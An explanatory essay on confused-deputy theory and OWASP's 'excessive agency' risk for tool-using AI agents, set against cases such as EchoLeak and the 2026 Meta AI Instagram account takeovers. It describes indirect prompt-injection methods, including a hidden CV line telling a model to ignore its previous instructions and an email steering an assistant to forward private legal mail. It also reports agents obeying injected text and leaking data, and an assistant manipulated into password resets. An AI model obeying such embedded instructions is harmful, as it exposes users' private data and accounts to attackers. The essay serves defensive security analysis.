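# Confused deputy and excessive agency: are an AI agent's excess permissions the flaw to report?

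## How an AI agent gets the authority to act, and how flaws are recorded

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model, such as a mailbox or a code repository. The model chooses which tools to call and with what inputs. Ordinary software then carries out those calls, using permissions granted by a person or organisation. Agents also read text written by strangers, who can sometimes word it to steer an agent into doing harm that its permissions allow.

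Two ideas in computer security concern the agent's authority rather than the stranger's text. A confused deputy is a program led into using its authority for a party that lacks it. The name comes from Norm Hardy's story about a compiler. Excessive agency is a category from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, for language-model systems with more functionality, permissions or autonomy than their purpose requires. Researchers and vendors disagree about whether an agent's excess permissions are themselves a flaw to report, or only the reason another flaw does so much damage.

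### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a mail assistant can search a mailbox and read and send messages. Its user, Anna, asks it to summarize this morning's mail.

The application, the ordinary program around the model, first assembles the prompt, which is the text the model will read. The prompt contains the developer's instructions, Anna's request and a description of each tool that gives its name, purpose and inputs. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* calls this arrangement a contract, in which the developer specifies the available operations and the model decides when and how to call them. The model receives each tool's description but never its code.

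The model then produces a structured request, in this case a call to the search tool with today's date as its input. In Anthropic's words, "the model never runs anything on its own". According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, such a request includes an identifier for matching the result to the call, the name of the tool, and the input. None of these records on whose behalf the model is making the call, or which sentence in the prompt led to it.

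Next the application runs the search, which requires a credential. When Anna installed the assistant, a consent screen showed her the access it requested, and she agreed. Her mail provider then issued the application a token, a string of characters that it presents with each request. Many services use bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that anyone who possesses such a token can use it without further proof of identity.

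A token's scope is the set of operations and resources it allows. Google's documentation shows that Gmail's scopes are coarse. One scope lets an application view all of a user's messages and settings, and another lets it send mail on the user's behalf. A broader one covers reading, composing and sending, and the broadest adds permanent deletion. None of the listed scopes limits whom an application may write to. Forwarding someone's private mail requires both the right to read and the right to send, but Google grades each scope separately and puts reading a whole mailbox in a stricter class than sending from it.

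The mail service now checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, and that its scope covers the operation. If a check fails, the service returns an error; *The Resource Server*, part of an online guide to OAuth, gives the standard reply for an expired token. If the token passes, the service returns the messages. The application adds them to the conversation and calls the model again. The model may then answer Anna or make another tool call. The loop repeats until the model makes no more tool calls.

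Every check in this sequence concerns the token. Suppose the model next calls the sending tool to email an address outside Anna's company. Anna may have wanted that message sent, or one of this morning's emails may have contained a line telling the assistant to send it. The mail service can receive an identical request in both cases, and the token is valid in both.

### Whose authority it is

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing. It defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore "the unit of accountability". In discussions of agents, "principal" usually means the person or system on whose behalf an action is taken. For most software, both meanings refer to the same person. When a stranger's email prompts the call, they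 refer to different people, because Anna is accountable to the mail service for a message that somebody else wanted.

Anna's assistant also runs on ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. Their practical example is the Unix file system, in which a program names the file to be opened and presents no credential, and the attempt succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program. The model in a typical assistant likewise never selects a credential, and can send a message just by naming the sending tool. The application does present a token, much as one presents a key, but it presents the same token with every call, whatever prompted the call.

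The standard advice on how much authority to grant is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder's paper made famous. Under this principle, a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. An earlier memo, *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973), credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. The principle is awkward to apply to an agent because "job" can mean the product's general purpose or the user's current task. A product that answers mail has to be able to send it, but the summary Anna asked for this morning requires no sending. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope they can, but the user approves scopes at installation, before anyone knows which tasks she will set. A scope can therefore suit the product and still be far too wide for most of the product's tasks on a given day.

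### Instructions that arrive in the mail

Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the intent of its developer or user. It is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker doesn't need access to the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. David C wrote the piece because he kept meeting security professionals who thought prompt injection was a new version of a familiar problem.

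In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name or a search term. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that the database never executes the data. David C argues that language models allow no such fix, because a model processes every part of its prompt in the same way, by predicting the next fragment of text. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritise instructions from the right source or by marking untrusted passages, but neither measure creates a boundary that the system enforces. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and designing the rest of the system on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes control the model. Developers would then plan for any damage an attacker could do with direct access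 to the tools.

In Anna's case, one of the morning's messages is from a stranger. After an ordinary greeting, it contains an instruction to forward her recent correspondence with her lawyer to an outside address. The search tool returns this message with the others, and its text enters the prompt alongside the developer's instructions and Anna's request. If the model follows the instruction, every other component works as designed: the application attaches Anna's token, the mail service confirms that the token covers reading and sending, and the emails go out.

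Fortune (2025) reported on a real flaw of this general kind, EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could trigger it by sending the user an email, without any malware, and could reach internal emails, spreadsheets and chats. The programmer Simon Willison calls the conditions that make such leaks possible the "lethal trifecta", which Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* explains as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A mail assistant that can send email meets all three conditions from the day it is installed, because the mailbox is private, strangers write to it, and sending is part of the product.

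### How flaws enter the public record

A researcher who discovers such an attack will usually report it to the vendor and often ask for a CVE identifier. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list of individual vulnerabilities in particular products. Each entry has a number, so that the vendor, its customers and the makers of security tools can be sure they are discussing the same problem. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) describe the list as a voluntary, international effort. CNAs are the organisations that may add to it. Some are researchers, national response teams or bug bounty companies, but many are vendors that assign numbers to flaws in their own products. The CNA whose remit best fits a flaw gets the first chance to number it. That CNA is often the product's vendor, so the vendor is often the first to decide whether its own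 product has a vulnerability at all, although others can dispute the decision.

A second catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), classifies the kinds of mistake that cause the vulnerabilities listed in CVE. MITRE, the American non-profit that launched CVE in 1999, began work on CWE in 2006. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, gives SQL injection (CWE-89) as an example in its glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*. A specific instance of SQL injection in a particular product would get a CVE number.

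MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that, in certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that someone can exploit, harming the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. An attack is the act of exploiting it, and MITRE catalogues recurring attack patterns separately. In SQL injection, for example, the weakness is pasting user input into a database command, the vulnerability is a login form that does this in version 2.1 of some product, and the attack is the string an intruder types into the form. In the case of Anna's mail, the attack is clearly the stranger's email, but the weakness and the vulnerability are less obvious. The term "prompt injection" doesn't identify them, because people use it both for the hostile text and for the susceptibility of the system that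 reads it.

The distinction matters in practice because a CVE record must state the vulnerability's type or cause, and should use a CWE entry to do so. A record can list several causes, but someone has to decide what they are, and a case from June 2026 shows how much room there is for judgment. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack by the security company Varonis on the enterprise version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could steal emails, security codes and private files after a single click. The attack combined one AI-specific flaw with two classic web bugs. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026), the whole chain was recorded under one number, CVE-2026-42824. Varonis rated it critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, a medium rating, because the victim had to click.

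### What to call the flaw

If the stranger's email makes Anna's assistant forward her private letters, a report could describe the flaw in any of three ways: the model obeyed the email, the assistant could send mail even though Anna had only asked for a summary, or nothing between the model and the mail service checked who wanted the mail sent.

The choice of flaw determines who has to act and what counts as a fix. If the flaw is the model's obedience, the company that trains the model is mainly responsible for the work, and a fix means that attacks succeed less often. If the flaw is the permission to send, the application's developer can withdraw the tool or ask for a narrower token, or Anna's employer can refuse the scope. That fix is easy to verify and works even if the model still obeys an attacker's instructions, but the assistant can no longer answer mail. If the flaw is the missing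 check, the developer has to build one, and the assistant keeps its abilities.

Quarkslab, a security firm, uses a toy medical assistant to show why a tool should check the user's authority. The assistant's tool fetched medical histories by patient number, and a tester logged in as patient 1 could get another patient's history by asking for it. Adding a sentence to the developer's instructions that restricted the model to the current patient stopped the direct request, but a hidden comment in a web page still got the assistant to reveal patient 2's records. A few lines of code in the tool fixed the problem by comparing the requested number with the logged-in user's identity. The model was Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, so the failure of the added instruction is weak evidence about newer models, but the code fix doesn't depend on the model.

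Checking the logged-in user's permissions would have stopped patient 1 from reading patient 2's records, because the application knew who was logged in and patient 1 has no right to those records. The same check would not have protected Anna's mail, because she has every right to read it and forward it to anyone she likes. A useful check would have to establish whether Anna or the stranger wanted the mail forwarded, and the tool call contains no information that would show this.

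The choice of which flaw to report also affects whether it gets a record at all. If the report is about the model's obedience, the vendor can respond that all language models share the problem. If it is about permissions, the vendor can respond that the user approved them. A report of a missing check in a specific product version looks much more like an ordinary CVE entry, if the researcher can say what the check should have been.

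## The confused deputy: authority used on behalf of the wrong party

The compiler story comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file for it to write debugging output to. The compiler also recorded statistics on which language features people used, in a file named STAT in the same directory. To allow this, Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

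SYSX also contained BILL, the billing information file. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system opened the file because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy explains why having the compiler check the file name wouldn't solve the problem. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse SYSX either, since some people with legitimate access to that directory may want their output in it. The programmers could hardly have written that check anyway, because the name SYSX didn't exist yet. Refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to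 revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file was added. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the licence. To notice the problem, an engineer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The customer lent it his authority by running it, and Tymshare gave it the licence. The compiler should have written the statistics under the licence and the debugging output under the customer's authority, but its requests to open a file did not indicate which authority to use. Hardy writes that the compiler "had no way of expressing these intents".

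Tymshare responded with a new system call to "switch hats", which let a program select one of its two authorities. The compiler could now ask to open the debugging file on the customer's authority alone, so a request for BILL would fail. But some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of authority that didn't involve files. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, with fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them down. Every new permission made some previously secure program insecure, and legitimate programs broke whenever a restriction was added.

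### Why a narrower licence would not have been enough

The licence seems too broad, because the compiler needed to write to only one file but was allowed to write to a whole directory. If Tymshare had limited the licence to STAT, the billing information would have survived.

Hardy notes in a parenthesis that any solution without capabilities must protect STAT too. Suppose the compiler's licence covers only STAT. A customer can give STAT as the name of the debugging file. The compiler passes the name to the operating system, which finds that the compiler may write to STAT, and the debugging output destroys the statistics. The compiler has only the permissions its work requires, but the customer can still use its authority to overwrite a file he has no right to change.

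The narrower licence would have limited the damage, because losing usage statistics harms a company less than losing billing records, but it would not have removed the confusion. The "switch hats" call removed the confusion without narrowing the licence. The licence still covered BILL, but the customer's trick stopped working once the compiler requested the debugging file on his authority. A deputy can therefore have either flaw, confusion or excess permissions, without the other.

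The separation is even clearer in Miller and colleagues' version of the story, where the compiler is allowed to write to BILL because recording charges is part of its job. It has no excess permission to remove, yet the attack works just as well. The fault, they write, is that the compiler "exercises its authority to write to BILL for the wrong purpose". They acknowledge in a footnote that they changed Hardy's original, and say the point is the same. The lesson about confused deputies is the same, but the two versions would lead to different reports. An auditor could fairly object to the compiler's licence in Hardy's version, but only to how the compiler used its authority in the later one.

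### What capabilities guarantee

Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, which the compiler would use only when writing statistics. The customer would supply a capability for the debugging file instead of a file name. A customer who may not write to BILL would have no capability for that file to hand over, so the compiler would need no list of forbidden names. Hardy's later employer, Key Logic, built the KeyKOS operating system on this principle. Hardy had feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage, but his capability systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, which record who may use each resource.

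Miller and colleagues trace the benefit to two properties. The first is the absence of ambient authority, which means a program must select the permission it uses. The compiler could then keep one key to BILL for recording charges and accept a separate key from the customer for debugging output. This works only if the program keeps track of what each key is for. A program that tries every key until one works can still be a confused deputy. The second property is "no designation without authority", meaning nobody can refer to a resource without having the right to use it. Under that rule, they argue, the common attack in which a malicious party names a resource it has no right to use "simply cannot occur".

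Thirteen years later Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), examined that guarantee mathematically. They began with what they believe to be the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. It applies to a program with a gap where an attacker can insert commands, and to the resources that the attacker would like to overwrite. In simplified notation, let V(c) be the final value of such a resource when the attacker inserts the commands c and the whole program runs to completion. Let W(c) be its final value when the attacker runs c alone, with only the attacker's own authority. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every c and every such resource, at least one of these conditions holds:

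- V(c′) = V(c) for all other commands c′, so the attacker has no control over the result.
- W(c″) = V(c) for some commands c″, so the attacker could have produced the same result without the deputy.

Hardy's compiler meets neither condition for BILL, because the customer controls what goes into the file and couldn't have written it there himself. Even with a narrower licence, the compiler would meet neither condition for STAT. The definition doesn't depend on how much authority the deputy holds or whether it needs that authority.

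Capabilities stop the attack on the compiler in this model, because a customer can't obtain a reference to a file he isn't allowed to write to. But Rajani and colleagues found other attacks that capabilities don't stop. In one example, a trusted program copies a value from a place the attacker can write to into a place he can't, as might happen in an SQL injection attack through a web server. In another, the program writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker controls. In both cases, the deputy already has the capability and uses it on the resource its programmer intended. The attacker supplies no reference but influences what the deputy writes, which Rajani and colleagues call implicit designation.

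They prove that capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack if privileged code never holds a capability for anything the attacker wants to overwrite but couldn't overwrite himself. They say this condition makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Their alternative is provenance tracking, in which the system labels each value by the least trusted source that influenced it and refuses to write a value with a low label to a protected place. If the system tracks only direct copying, it misses the example with 41 and 42. If it also tracks the influence of conditions and loops, it stops every attack in the model, but it adds more run-time overhead and halts some harmless programs.

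This full tracking enforces information-flow integrity, an older and stricter property under which untrusted data may not influence trusted data at all. Rajani and colleagues show that any program with this property is free from confused deputy attacks, but that a program can also be free from them without it. For example, a program that copies an untrusted value into a trusted location breaks information-flow integrity, but if it has no gap where an attacker could insert commands, there is no attacker and so no confused deputy attack.

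Some influence is also legitimate. A customer who compiles a longer program should get a larger bill, so his input has to affect the billing file. Rajani and colleagues therefore let programmers mark code as "endorsed" if it acts on an outsider's input on purpose, and they exempt endorsed code from the definition. A mail assistant would need a very large exemption, because a summary of Anna's inbox consists of what other people wrote to her.

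The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Miller and colleagues claimed only that capabilities prevent attacks in which someone names a resource he has no right to, and the later proof supports that claim. Rajani and colleagues object to the broader reading that capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack, which they think a summary diagram in the 2003 paper encourages. The same limit appears in work on AI agents. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a capability design for agents that delegate tasks to each other, includes a proof that capability checks alone can't prevent leaks through a channel that is both authorised and visible to outsiders.

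### An agent that reads a hostile email

The stranger who wrote to Anna's assistant asked for her letters to her lawyer by description, much as Tymshare's customer asked for BILL by name. In a capability system, a description would not be enough, because he would have to hand over a capability for the letters. But the assistant's job is to turn descriptions into tool calls, so it will look up the letters with the permissions Anna gave it. The model therefore again lets people request things by name without the authority to access them, even if every tool behind it uses capabilities. Restricting the destination to addresses the stranger may use would not stop him either, since he has every right to receive mail at his own address.

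Whether this counts as a confused deputy depends on whose permissions we compare with the agent's. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term when the logged-in user lacks a permission that the agent holds. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent has administrative access to the personnel database. Quarkslab's medical assistant, which showed one patient another's records, fits that definition. Anna's assistant doesn't, because Anna is the logged-in user and is allowed to do everything the assistant did. Hardy's broader idea also covers her case, because the assistant's authority benefits the stranger, who has no authority of their own.

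MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses also takes the broader view. MITRE's *CWE-441* describes a product that receives a request and passes it on without preserving its original source, so that the request appears to come from the product. Proxies do this legitimately all the time, so MITRE sets three conditions for calling it a vulnerability:

- The product has different access from the party that sent the request. The assistant holds Anna's token, and the stranger doesn't.
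- The attacker can't make the request directly. The mail service would reject any attempt by the stranger to read Anna's mailbox or send from her account.
- The attacker can create a request that the product doesn't explicitly intend to forward on his behalf. The stranger's instruction qualifies, although this is the loosest fit, because developers seldom write down which messages an assistant should send and for whom.

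A product can meet all of these conditions with only the access it needs. They require only that it have some access the attacker lacks, as any useful mail assistant does, however carefully its developer has limited its permissions.

MITRE's main remedy is to forward the identity of whoever initiated a request all the way to the target. In its example, untrusted code on a chip is not allowed to read certain secret registers, but it gets around the restriction by instructing a memory controller to copy them. The controller makes the copy under its own identity. If it forwards the code's identity instead, the access rules block the copy.

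That remedy suits the controller because each of its instructions has one source. Anna's assistant generates a tool call from a prompt with many authors. The application may well have a record of who wrote each passage, but it has no record of which passages led the model to make the call. To be safe, it could treat every call as coming from the least trusted author in the prompt, roughly as provenance tracking would. David C recommends a similar rule, which he credits to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to those of that person. The rule would defeat the stranger, but applied literally, it would also stop the assistant from sending a reply Anna had asked for if the model had read the stranger's message first.

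The source of a request is even harder to trace when several agents share a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment, and the agent passes it to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that its task was read-only. The second agent presents a valid credential and the payment goes through. The payment service can verify who is calling, but can't tell that the text of a message caused the call. Passing on the read-only limit would be an easy partial fix, because the second agent could then refuse the payment without knowing who wrote the message.

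MITRE notes that one could argue a confused deputy is fundamental to most vulnerabilities that require an active attacker. A program with an SQL injection flaw already has permission to use the database, and a program with a buffer overflow already has permission to run code. In each case, the attacker makes the program use that permission in an unexpected way. If that argument is right, "confused deputy" describes almost any attack on a vulnerable program without identifying what the programmer did wrong. Developers could fix SQL injection only after someone had identified the mistake as mixing commands with data. A report that only calls Anna's assistant a confused deputy gives the assistant's developer little to work on. MITRE advises anyone classifying a vulnerability to look for a more specific entry first.

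Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, suggests a more specific mistake, which is to control which tools an agent may use without checking whether it may make a particular call with particular inputs. He calls the first kind of control capability gating. He examined the public code of three agent toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three controlled the choice of tools by default, but none had a default check on the inputs that would block an unauthorised call. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant and a scripted model response, LangChain changed the merchant's payout account to the attacker's because it checked only that the tool existed and that the account number had the right format. He writes that the model "effectively supplies both the action and the authorization fact".

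His remedy is a check in ordinary code, based on rules that the operator writes and the model can't alter. In the demonstration it blocked the same call, because the attacker's account wasn't on the merchant's list. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get round it. The method works well for payout accounts, which rarely change and which the operator knows beforehand. It would do less for Anna, since nobody can list in advance everyone she may want to write to, or which letters she may want to send them.

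### Whether a language model can stop being confusable

By calling language models "inherently confusable", David C sets them apart from the classical confused deputies, which developers can fix.

Tymshare fixed the problem with the debugging file by giving Hardy's compiler a way to select an authority. This worked because one fixed piece of code wrote the statistics and another wrote the debugging output, so each could always select the right authority, whatever name the customer typed. A model with the same facility would have to choose an authority after reading the attacker's text, which might contain arguments for choosing Anna's. The facility is of limited use if the attacker can change what the model is trying to do.

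David C links to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, for evidence on how well existing defences work. They tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model produce harmful content). The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested against a fixed collection of attacks or against automated searches that took no account of the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, put considerable resources into improving them, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

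The study is strong evidence against relying on any of those 12 defences, and against trusting a low attack rate from a fixed test. It can't establish that every future model will be vulnerable, and David C claims only "a good chance" that no complete fix will ever come. Models differ in how often a given attack succeeds against them. In tests that Mellafe Zuvic reports, 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models, and one flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, never did. But those tests used prepared attacks, so even a score of zero doesn't show what would happen with an attacker who kept revising the text.

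For the rest of the system, David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, and logs that reveal failed attempts. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model. His argument gives the best reason so far for fixing permissions, since developers can reduce an agent's authority even if they can't make it less confusable. But Hardy's warning about STAT still applies, because the agent needs some authority to be useful to Anna, and an attacker who controls the model can misuse it.

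### The takeover of Instagram accounts

A 2026 case shows how a deputy can fail without any hidden instructions. In March, Meta announced that its AI support assistant would reach all Facebook and Instagram accounts and would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Attackers then opened chats with the assistant, claimed to be locked out of other people's accounts, and gave it their own email addresses. The assistant sent a code to the new address, which let the attackers reset the password. SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* reported that they also used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to appear near the real owner. They took over the Obama White House's dormant account and the retailer Sephora's account. They also collected short account names, which Krebs on Security (2026)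 reported were allegedly worth more than half a million dollars.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people as affected and date the breach from April 17, about six weeks before Meta discovered it on May 31. Internal documents described in The Star's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) put the number of attacked accounts at more than 34,000. Early reports claimed that the attack also defeated two-factor authentication, but Meta later said the attackers could log in only to accounts without it.

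Meta blamed a bug in a separate part of the code, not the model or its permissions. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" but that the bug kept the system from properly checking whether the email address in the request matched the one on the account. A spokesperson told reporters that the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself". Experts who spoke to Reuters instead emphasized that technology companies give AI systems sweeping authority over tasks such as account recovery while those systems remain open to manipulation, according to Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness*.

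Meta's argument is stronger on the immediate cause. The attackers had no right to the accounts, the assistant had the power to reset them, and nothing established whether a reset depended on the requester's right or the assistant's power. By Hardy's standard, that makes the assistant a confused deputy. A more sceptical model might have refused some of the requests, but a working check would have protected the accounts even if the assistant had believed every request. Such a check was feasible because Meta's records already contained the necessary information, whereas in Anna's case no record exists of who wanted her letters forwarded.

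It is harder to say whether the assistant had too much permission. An account recovery tool has to be able to send reset links. But if Meta is right that the system should have rejected every unfamiliar address, the tool didn't need to accept addresses from the chat at all. Restricting it to the address on file would have stopped the attackers from redirecting the links. On this view, the missing check and the excess permission are the same mistake. SecurityWeek, however, lists linking new email addresses among the assistant's duties, and users who have lost access to an old mailbox need that service. Meta can't remove the permission for those users, so it has to find a reliable way to check who is asking.

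Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) also attributes the takeovers to missing authorisation. It explains that companies overlook the problem because support workers used to notice when a stranger tried to redirect a celebrity's account, so nobody had written that judgment into software. A chat message also lacks the caller's identity, which a direct request to a service would carry. The article proposes a line of code that refuses to change the recovery address unless the session belongs to the account's owner. That would have stopped the attackers, but it would also turn away the people the tool is meant to help, who can't log in to prove who they are. Recovery has to rest on some other evidence, which has weaknesses too. SecurityWeek reported that when the assistant asked for a selfie, attackers submitted photos of the victims that they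 had altered with AI.

Meta disabled the assistant on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the reset links sent through the faulty code. Before bringing the tool back, the company promised to fix the email address check and review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. Its list of longer-term measures did not include reducing the assistant's permissions.

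## Excessive agency: more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs

A confused deputy acts for somebody who lacks its authority, but excessive agency doesn't require such a person. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The common triggers it lists include prompt injection, badly written but harmless prompts, and poorly performing models.

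Suppose a mail assistant is meant only to summarize messages, but its developer also gave it a tool for sending them. A client writes that Thursday may be difficult. The model misreads the message and sends the client a cancellation in the user's name. The assistant isn't a confused deputy, because MITRE's conditions for that weakness presuppose an attacker and nobody tricked it. Under OWASP's definition of excessive agency, it has the same vulnerability as an assistant that forwards private mail to a stranger, because both can send mail and neither needs to for its job.

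Other organisations use the term more narrowly. Google's Android Developers guide, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, also calls excessive agency a vulnerability, and a critical one, but describes a model with overly broad permissions that someone can trick into doing harm. That description doesn't cover the mistaken cancellation.

### Three root causes

OWASP traces excessive agency to one or more of three causes, and gives examples of each. It calls an agent's tools "extensions".

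- **Excessive functionality.** A developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository and picks a ready-made tool that can also modify and delete them.
- **Excessive permissions.** A tool meant only to read a database logs in with an account that can also insert, change and delete records.
- **Excessive autonomy.** A tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

Developers reduce excess functionality by changing the tool, and excess permissions by changing the credential it uses. If the document tool has no delete function, the model can't request a deletion through it, although another tool that shares the credential might still delete things. If the credential is narrowed instead, the model can still request a deletion, but the repository refuses it. OWASP recommends both measures, and narrowing the credential protects the documents even if the tool has a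 bug.

Another of OWASP's examples of excessive permissions looks much more like a confused deputy. A tool that reads the current user's files connects to the document store with a privileged account that can open everyone's files. Quarkslab's medical assistant had the same problem with patient records. OWASP recommends running each tool in the context of the user who made the request, with the minimum privileges necessary, so that the document store can apply that user's permissions. This wouldn't help Anna, whose permissions already allow her to read her letters and send them anywhere.

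Excess autonomy is different from excess permissions, since two agents can hold identical permissions while only one waits for approval. OWASP's preventive measures also include complete mediation, the principle that a system should check every request against its security policy. OWASP recommends that downstream systems, not the model, decide whether an action is allowed. Anyone reporting "excessive agency" therefore has to specify which fix is needed, because the developer might have to remove a tool, narrow a token, add a confirmation step or build a missing check.

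### From eighth place to third

OWASP ranked excessive agency eighth in its first list of risks for language-model applications, in 2023, and sixth in the 2025 edition, as LLM06:2025. In the current edition, published in August 2026, it ranks third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information (OWASP, 2026). Only unbounded consumption, which covers runaway computing costs, rose by more places.

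The 2026 edition is the first to use incident data. According to the software security company ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them. About 86% of the records (6,639) had enough detail to classify. The incidents count for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counts for the rest. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because they didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgment of hundreds of people. The incident data can still move an entry by a tier when it differs widely from the vote.

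Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the vote and the incident data matched most clearly on excessive agency, although it also says sensitive information disclosure was the only entry on which they matched fully. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity makes the same point about excessive agency in OWASP's announcement. Since the vote carries three times the weight of the incident data and both pointed the same way, the vote alone would probably have raised the entry. The incident data had a more visible effect on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the data.

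The definition of excessive agency changed much less than its ranking. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) finds the same root causes as before and few changes to the recommended measures. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from NTTデータ先端技術, an NTT Data company in Japan, attributes the rise in ranking to the spread of agents and notes that OWASP added nothing special to the entry. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that developers were mostly building chat interfaces and single-step tools when the list began, and that agents with memory, file access and multistep tasks are now the norm.

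We can't tell from incident data whether excess permissions are a flaw in themselves. A record that an agent deleted a database doesn't show whether deleting databases was part of its job. Many incidents also have more than one cause. If a hostile email makes an agent leak files, the incident could reasonably be labelled prompt injection or excessive agency, and the choice affects how both are ranked. Prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten if risks were ranked by incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but labelling could also explain some of the gap between prompt injection's rank and its incident count.

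A diagram in the 2026 edition classifies excessive agency differently from the definition. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology site, describes the diagram as a set of rings, with the ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and the final impacts at the centre. OWASP puts excessive agency among the amplifiers, which make other faults more harmful, whereas the definition treats the excess itself as the vulnerability. A dashed outline also marks excessive agency as a possible way in, for example when the agent has already called a compromised tool. The diagram and the definition can be reconciled, because the diagram traces attacks and the definition also covers accidents. But people who argue that permissions only determine the size of the damage can now cite OWASP too.

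### The separate list for agents

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agentic applications, with input from more than 100 security researchers and others. It includes goal hijacking, tool misuse and privilege abuse, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. OWASP intends the older list for models that are components of an application and the newer one for models that act and have tools and memory. The 2026 entry on excessive agency refers readers to the agentic list for those cases.

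The newer terms describe what an agent does, while excessive agency describes what the developer or user gave it. An agent can misuse a tool it needs, or have a dangerous tool for years without misusing it. Someone investigating a leak will find tool misuse in the agent's logs, but has to compare the agent's permissions with its purpose to find excessive agency.

### What counts as excess

Let G be the set of permissions an agent holds and N the set it needs. The excess is G − N, the permissions it holds but doesn't need.

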